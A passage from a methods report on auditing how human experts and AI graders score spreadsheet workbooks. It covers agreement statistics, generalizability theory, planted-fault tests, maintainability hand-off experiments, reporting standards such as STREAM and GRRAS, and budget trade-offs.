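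An audit also needs to specify which statistic it reports, because "alpha" can refer either to agreement between raters or to internal consistency, which measures whether scores on different criteria rise and fall together. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), alpha never exceeded 0.10 for agreement between raters on the criteria, but reached 0.95 for internal consistency. A reader who saw only "alpha = 0.95" could easily mistake it for agreement between raters.

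An audit should report how many points its graders differed by alongside its main result. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without added skills on a cancer-research task. The difference in expert scores between the two groups of agents was smaller than the average disagreement between two experts about the same output. Averaging over many outputs can make a difference this small detectable, but the paper warns against treating its scores as precise.

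For each gate, the team should publish the counts of verdicts. Suppose the gate fails any workbook with pasted values in its main forecast:

| | Experts fail the workbook | Experts pass the workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Most graders fail it | 2 | 1 |
| Most graders pass it | 3 | 9 |

The graders caught only two of the five workbooks that the experts failed, even though the two groups agreed on 11 of the 15 workbooks (73%).

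### A list of disagreements

Numbers don't explain why people disagreed, so the team should keep a written list from its meeting, sorted by type:

| Type | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | Only one grader found the hidden rows | Correct the final score |
| Same fault, different criterion | One grader deducts for a typed interest figure under debt, another under transparency | Compare the combined points for construction |
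| Unclear rule | The rubric doesn't cover a model that is flexible in all but one input | Rewrite the rule |
| Difference of opinion | One expert finds the formulas easy to follow and the other doesn't | Report both views |

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) traces a large disagreement about a Thai bar-exam answer to an unclear rule. Three examiners agreed that the answer reached the right conclusion but gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer left out a decisive citation, and the marking rules didn't specify whether that made the reasoning unusable or merely imperfect. One more sentence in the rules could have settled this, but more careful marking would not have helped, since all three examiners had seen the omission.

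### Where the variance comes from

Generalizability theory splits the variance of a set of scores into parts with different causes. First, the team divides each score by the maximum for its criterion. The score that grader $g$ gives workbook $w$ on criterion $c$ is then

$$X_{wgc} = \mu + w + g + c + (wg) + (wc) + (gc) + e$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and each other term is a departure from it. Here is what the terms mean, with invented variances for a set of maintainability criteria:

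| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Some workbooks are better overall | 40 |
| Grader | Some graders are stricter overall | 20 |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to meet | 15 |
| Work × grader | A grader likes a particular workbook more than others do | 30 |
| Work × criterion | A workbook has its own strengths and weaknesses | 20 |
| Grader × criterion | A grader is stricter about one criterion than about the rest | 10 |
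| Remainder | Everything else, including slips | 60 |

A decision study uses these variances to predict how reliable a different design would be. If $n_g$ graders score each workbook on $n_c$ criteria, the reliability of a workbook's average for ranking purposes is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{wg}^2}{n_g}+\dfrac{\sigma_{wc}^2}{n_c}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_g n_c}}$$

One grader with four criteria gives 40 / 90, or 0.44. Tripling the criteria raises this to 0.52, while tripling the graders raises it to 0.67, although both designs need 12 scores per workbook. Adding graders helps more here because graders often disagree about particular workbooks. If the work × grader variance were 5 and the work × criterion variance 45, tripling the criteria would be better, giving 0.74 compared with 0.69 for tripling the graders.

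Grader strictness matters when outputs are judged against a pass mark, so the team has to add $\sigma_g^2/n_g$ and $\sigma_{gc}^2/(n_g n_c)$ to the denominator. With three graders and four criteria, the result is then only 0.59.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a larger example with simulated scores. Three AI models rate 120 written requests by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and scoring each request five times per wording. Repeated scores from one model with one wording agree very well (median alpha 0.93), but the reliability of a single score is only 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Scoring a request five times with the same model and wording raises this to 0.78, whereas four scores from two models and two wordings give 0.88. Similarly, having one grader score everything five times in the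 workbook audit would be a poor use of the money.

Kishore also shows how imprecise these variances can be. The estimated variance in strictness between the three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An audit with three graders would face the same problem, so its decision study could only be a rough guide.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied the theory to real essay scores, comparing human and AI raters. With two tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI, and it rose for both with more tasks.

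*Knowledge without Wisdom* used variance decomposition to study why 16 language models misjudged mathematics lessons. Trained experts had rated the same lessons, and the researchers had estimates of how much each teacher's students learned. They defined error as the squared difference between a model's rating and the students' gains, then split the variance of these errors by source. The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variance and the choice of prompt for 2%, while the combination of model, rubric item and lesson accounted for 19%. Switching models would therefore mostly change which lessons were misjudged.

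That analysis covers the models' errors and doesn't split up the experts' scores. In a separate comparison, the models' ratings correlated more with one another than with the experts' ratings. When the researchers kept only the ratings on which three models agreed, the match with students' gains often got worse.

### More graders or more workbooks?

When comparing builders, the number of tasks often matters more than the number of graders. GPT-5.4's 9.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 in FrontierFinance has a margin of error of about 11 points over ten tasks. If the 3.4-point scatter estimated earlier comes equally from the graders and the expert, removing all of the graders' random error would cut the margin only to about 10.7 points, but doubling the number of tasks would cut it to about 7. Neither change would remove an offset that favoured one system.

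The balance differs where people disagree more. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) analysed ratings of subjective matters such as toxicity and found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results. A team that doesn't know which case applies to it can first run a small pilot with every combination of the factors that will vary, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) advises, to see where most of the variance lies.

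*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that has people rate AI drawings, uses a simpler rule. If two people's ratings of the same drawing correlate at $\rho_1$, with strictness counted as error, the number of raters needed for an average with a reliability of 0.75 is

$$k = \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}$$

rounded up. At a correlation of 0.39, which the benchmark's authors calculated from an earlier set of human drawings, that means five raters.

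### Tests that replace opinion

None of these methods can detect an error that every grader shares. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making the AI raters reward longer answers. It appeared only when Kishore checked the scores against answer length, and not in the reliability figures or the agreement with human raters. For workbooks, the team can check the graders' opinions against what happens when someone uses the file.

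The simplest test is to change an input, such as the interest rate on a loan, and see whether the results update. The assistant needs a correct answer to compare with, because a result can change and still be wrong. It also helps to try an unusual value, such as earnings too low to cover the interest.

A second test extends the forecast by a year or postpones its start. The assistant counts the cells that need editing and checks whether the balance sheet still balances. If the task never mentioned a longer forecast, failing a workbook on this test would be unfair to its builder. The team should state the requirement in the instructions or report the result separately from the score.

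### Planting faults

The team can also plant faults and record which graders find them. Yen and colleagues did this to test the automated judge in MBABench, inserting errors of 15 types into seven correct workbooks. The judge caught 50 of the 54 errors, including all five cases of hard-coded values. It missed two of the four errors in colour scheme and both errors in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when someone copies it. Such an error can leave the current answer correct but produce a wrong one when someone copies the formula into a new year.

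In the 30-workbook audit, the assistant could slip three extra workbooks into the graders' piles, each a sound model with four planted faults. The three graders would then have 36 chances in total to catch a planted fault. The assistant could also check their findings against a list of the planted faults to identify any that all three missed.

The MBABench-2.0 judge's lower miss rate on planted faults suggests that they can be easier to find than real ones. The detection rate is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how many real faults graders find. Graders who miss half of the planted faults probably miss many real ones too, but even finding all 12 doesn't prove that they catch every real fault.

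### Giving the work to someone else

The most direct test of maintainability is to have a second person make a specified change and measure the time and errors. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with software, in which 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, completed tasks.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Forty of them worked on code written with AI help and 35 on code written without it.

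| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The 37-minute difference in median time has a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A second, Bayesian analysis suggested a small code quality advantage of about 0.1 points when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

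The experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of code are equally maintainable. Borg and colleagues aimed for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The first-phase developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The researchers collected the data in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly before developers gave whole tasks to autonomous agents.

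The nearly identical quality scores also hide differences in specific design problems. An overcomplicated method got worse in 55% of the solutions that built on AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others. Developers who built on code written without AI more often passed many loose values between methods, another sign of poor design (26% compared with 8%).

For the workbook audit, ten analysts could each make the same change, such as adding a second loan, to six workbooks, two built by people and four by AI. This would test each of 30 workbooks twice, and a fast analyst wouldn't favour either kind because every analyst would work on the same mix. Sixty trials would probably be too few to compare times precisely, but they would still show which workbooks break and whether the ones that graders called maintainable are quicker to change.

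### What reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard for reports on whether AI models have dangerous capabilities, so far limited to chemical and biological tests. The standard drew on feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Three of its 28 criteria cover grading by people. GRRAS, a 2011 medical checklist for agreement studies, has 15 items.

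| What to report | STREAM | GRRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' qualifications or experience | Yes | Yes |
| Number of graders | Yes | Yes |
| Whether grading was blind | Yes | Yes |
| How graders settled disagreements | Yes | Not specifically |
| An agreement statistic | Yes | Yes |
| A margin of error for that statistic | No | Yes |
| The number of repeat gradings and the interval between them | No | Yes |
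| The mean difference between graders | No | Not specifically |
| Agreement on each criterion | No | Not specifically |

Under STREAM, a report earns partial credit for stating whether grader agreement was high, and usually earns full credit for giving one suitable statistic. McCaslin and colleagues list Spearman's correlation as one example, so the two correlations in FrontierFinance would probably qualify. Evaluators should also flag disagreements that have important implications for the result. STREAM's example answer goes further than this rule by naming the kinds of question on which graders agreed most and least.

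These limits are partly deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that wouldn't add much work for companies. It assesses only how well a report describes an evaluation, so a report could comply fully even if the test it describes is badly flawed.

Newer guidance is still emerging. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) mentions a 2026 reporting protocol for automated judges by Usami and colleagues. Pittelkow and colleagues have published a plan to review how methods for reliability and agreement studies have developed.

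### What to keep when money is short

At two and a half hours per scorecard, the full plan is expensive:

| Step | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three graders score 30 workbooks | 90 scorecards | 225 |
| Two experts score 15 workbooks | 30 scorecards | 75 |
| Five people regrade three workbooks each | 15 scorecards | 37.5 |
| Three graders score three workbooks with planted faults | 9 scorecards | 22.5 |
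| Ten analysts change six workbooks each | 60 one-hour trials | 60 |
| Total | | 420 |

FrontierFinance reports just over 50 hours of grading. Few teams could do eight times as much. Poeltl and colleagues had experts annotate only 12 workbooks because the work takes so long.

Whatever its budget, a team should hide who built each workbook, give every grader a mix of both kinds, lock the original scores, and publish the mean difference and agreement for each part of the rubric. These steps take almost no time or money. Changing one input in all 30 workbooks might take a day.

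Dividing the workbooks among the graders saves the most time. Each grader could score ten workbooks in full, including three or four made by people, which takes 75 hours in total. For ten of the 30 workbooks, the other two graders and both experts would then score only the construction criteria. At about an hour per workbook for each person, that adds 40 hours, bringing the total to about 115. This design concentrates the repeated scoring on the criteria where graders are most likely to disagree.

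This smaller version omits the regrading and the trial with ten analysts, and it can't detect disagreement about figures. A strict grader can also lower the scores of the ten workbooks that only that grader scored in full. A statistical model that uses the shared workbooks to estimate each grader's severity, such as the many-facet Rasch model that *LLM Judges as Raters* describes, can partly correct for this. If one more day of an expert's time is available, a good use would be regrading construction in a few workbooks, because without that the team can't tell whether graders have a settled disagreement or an expert is grading inconsistently.
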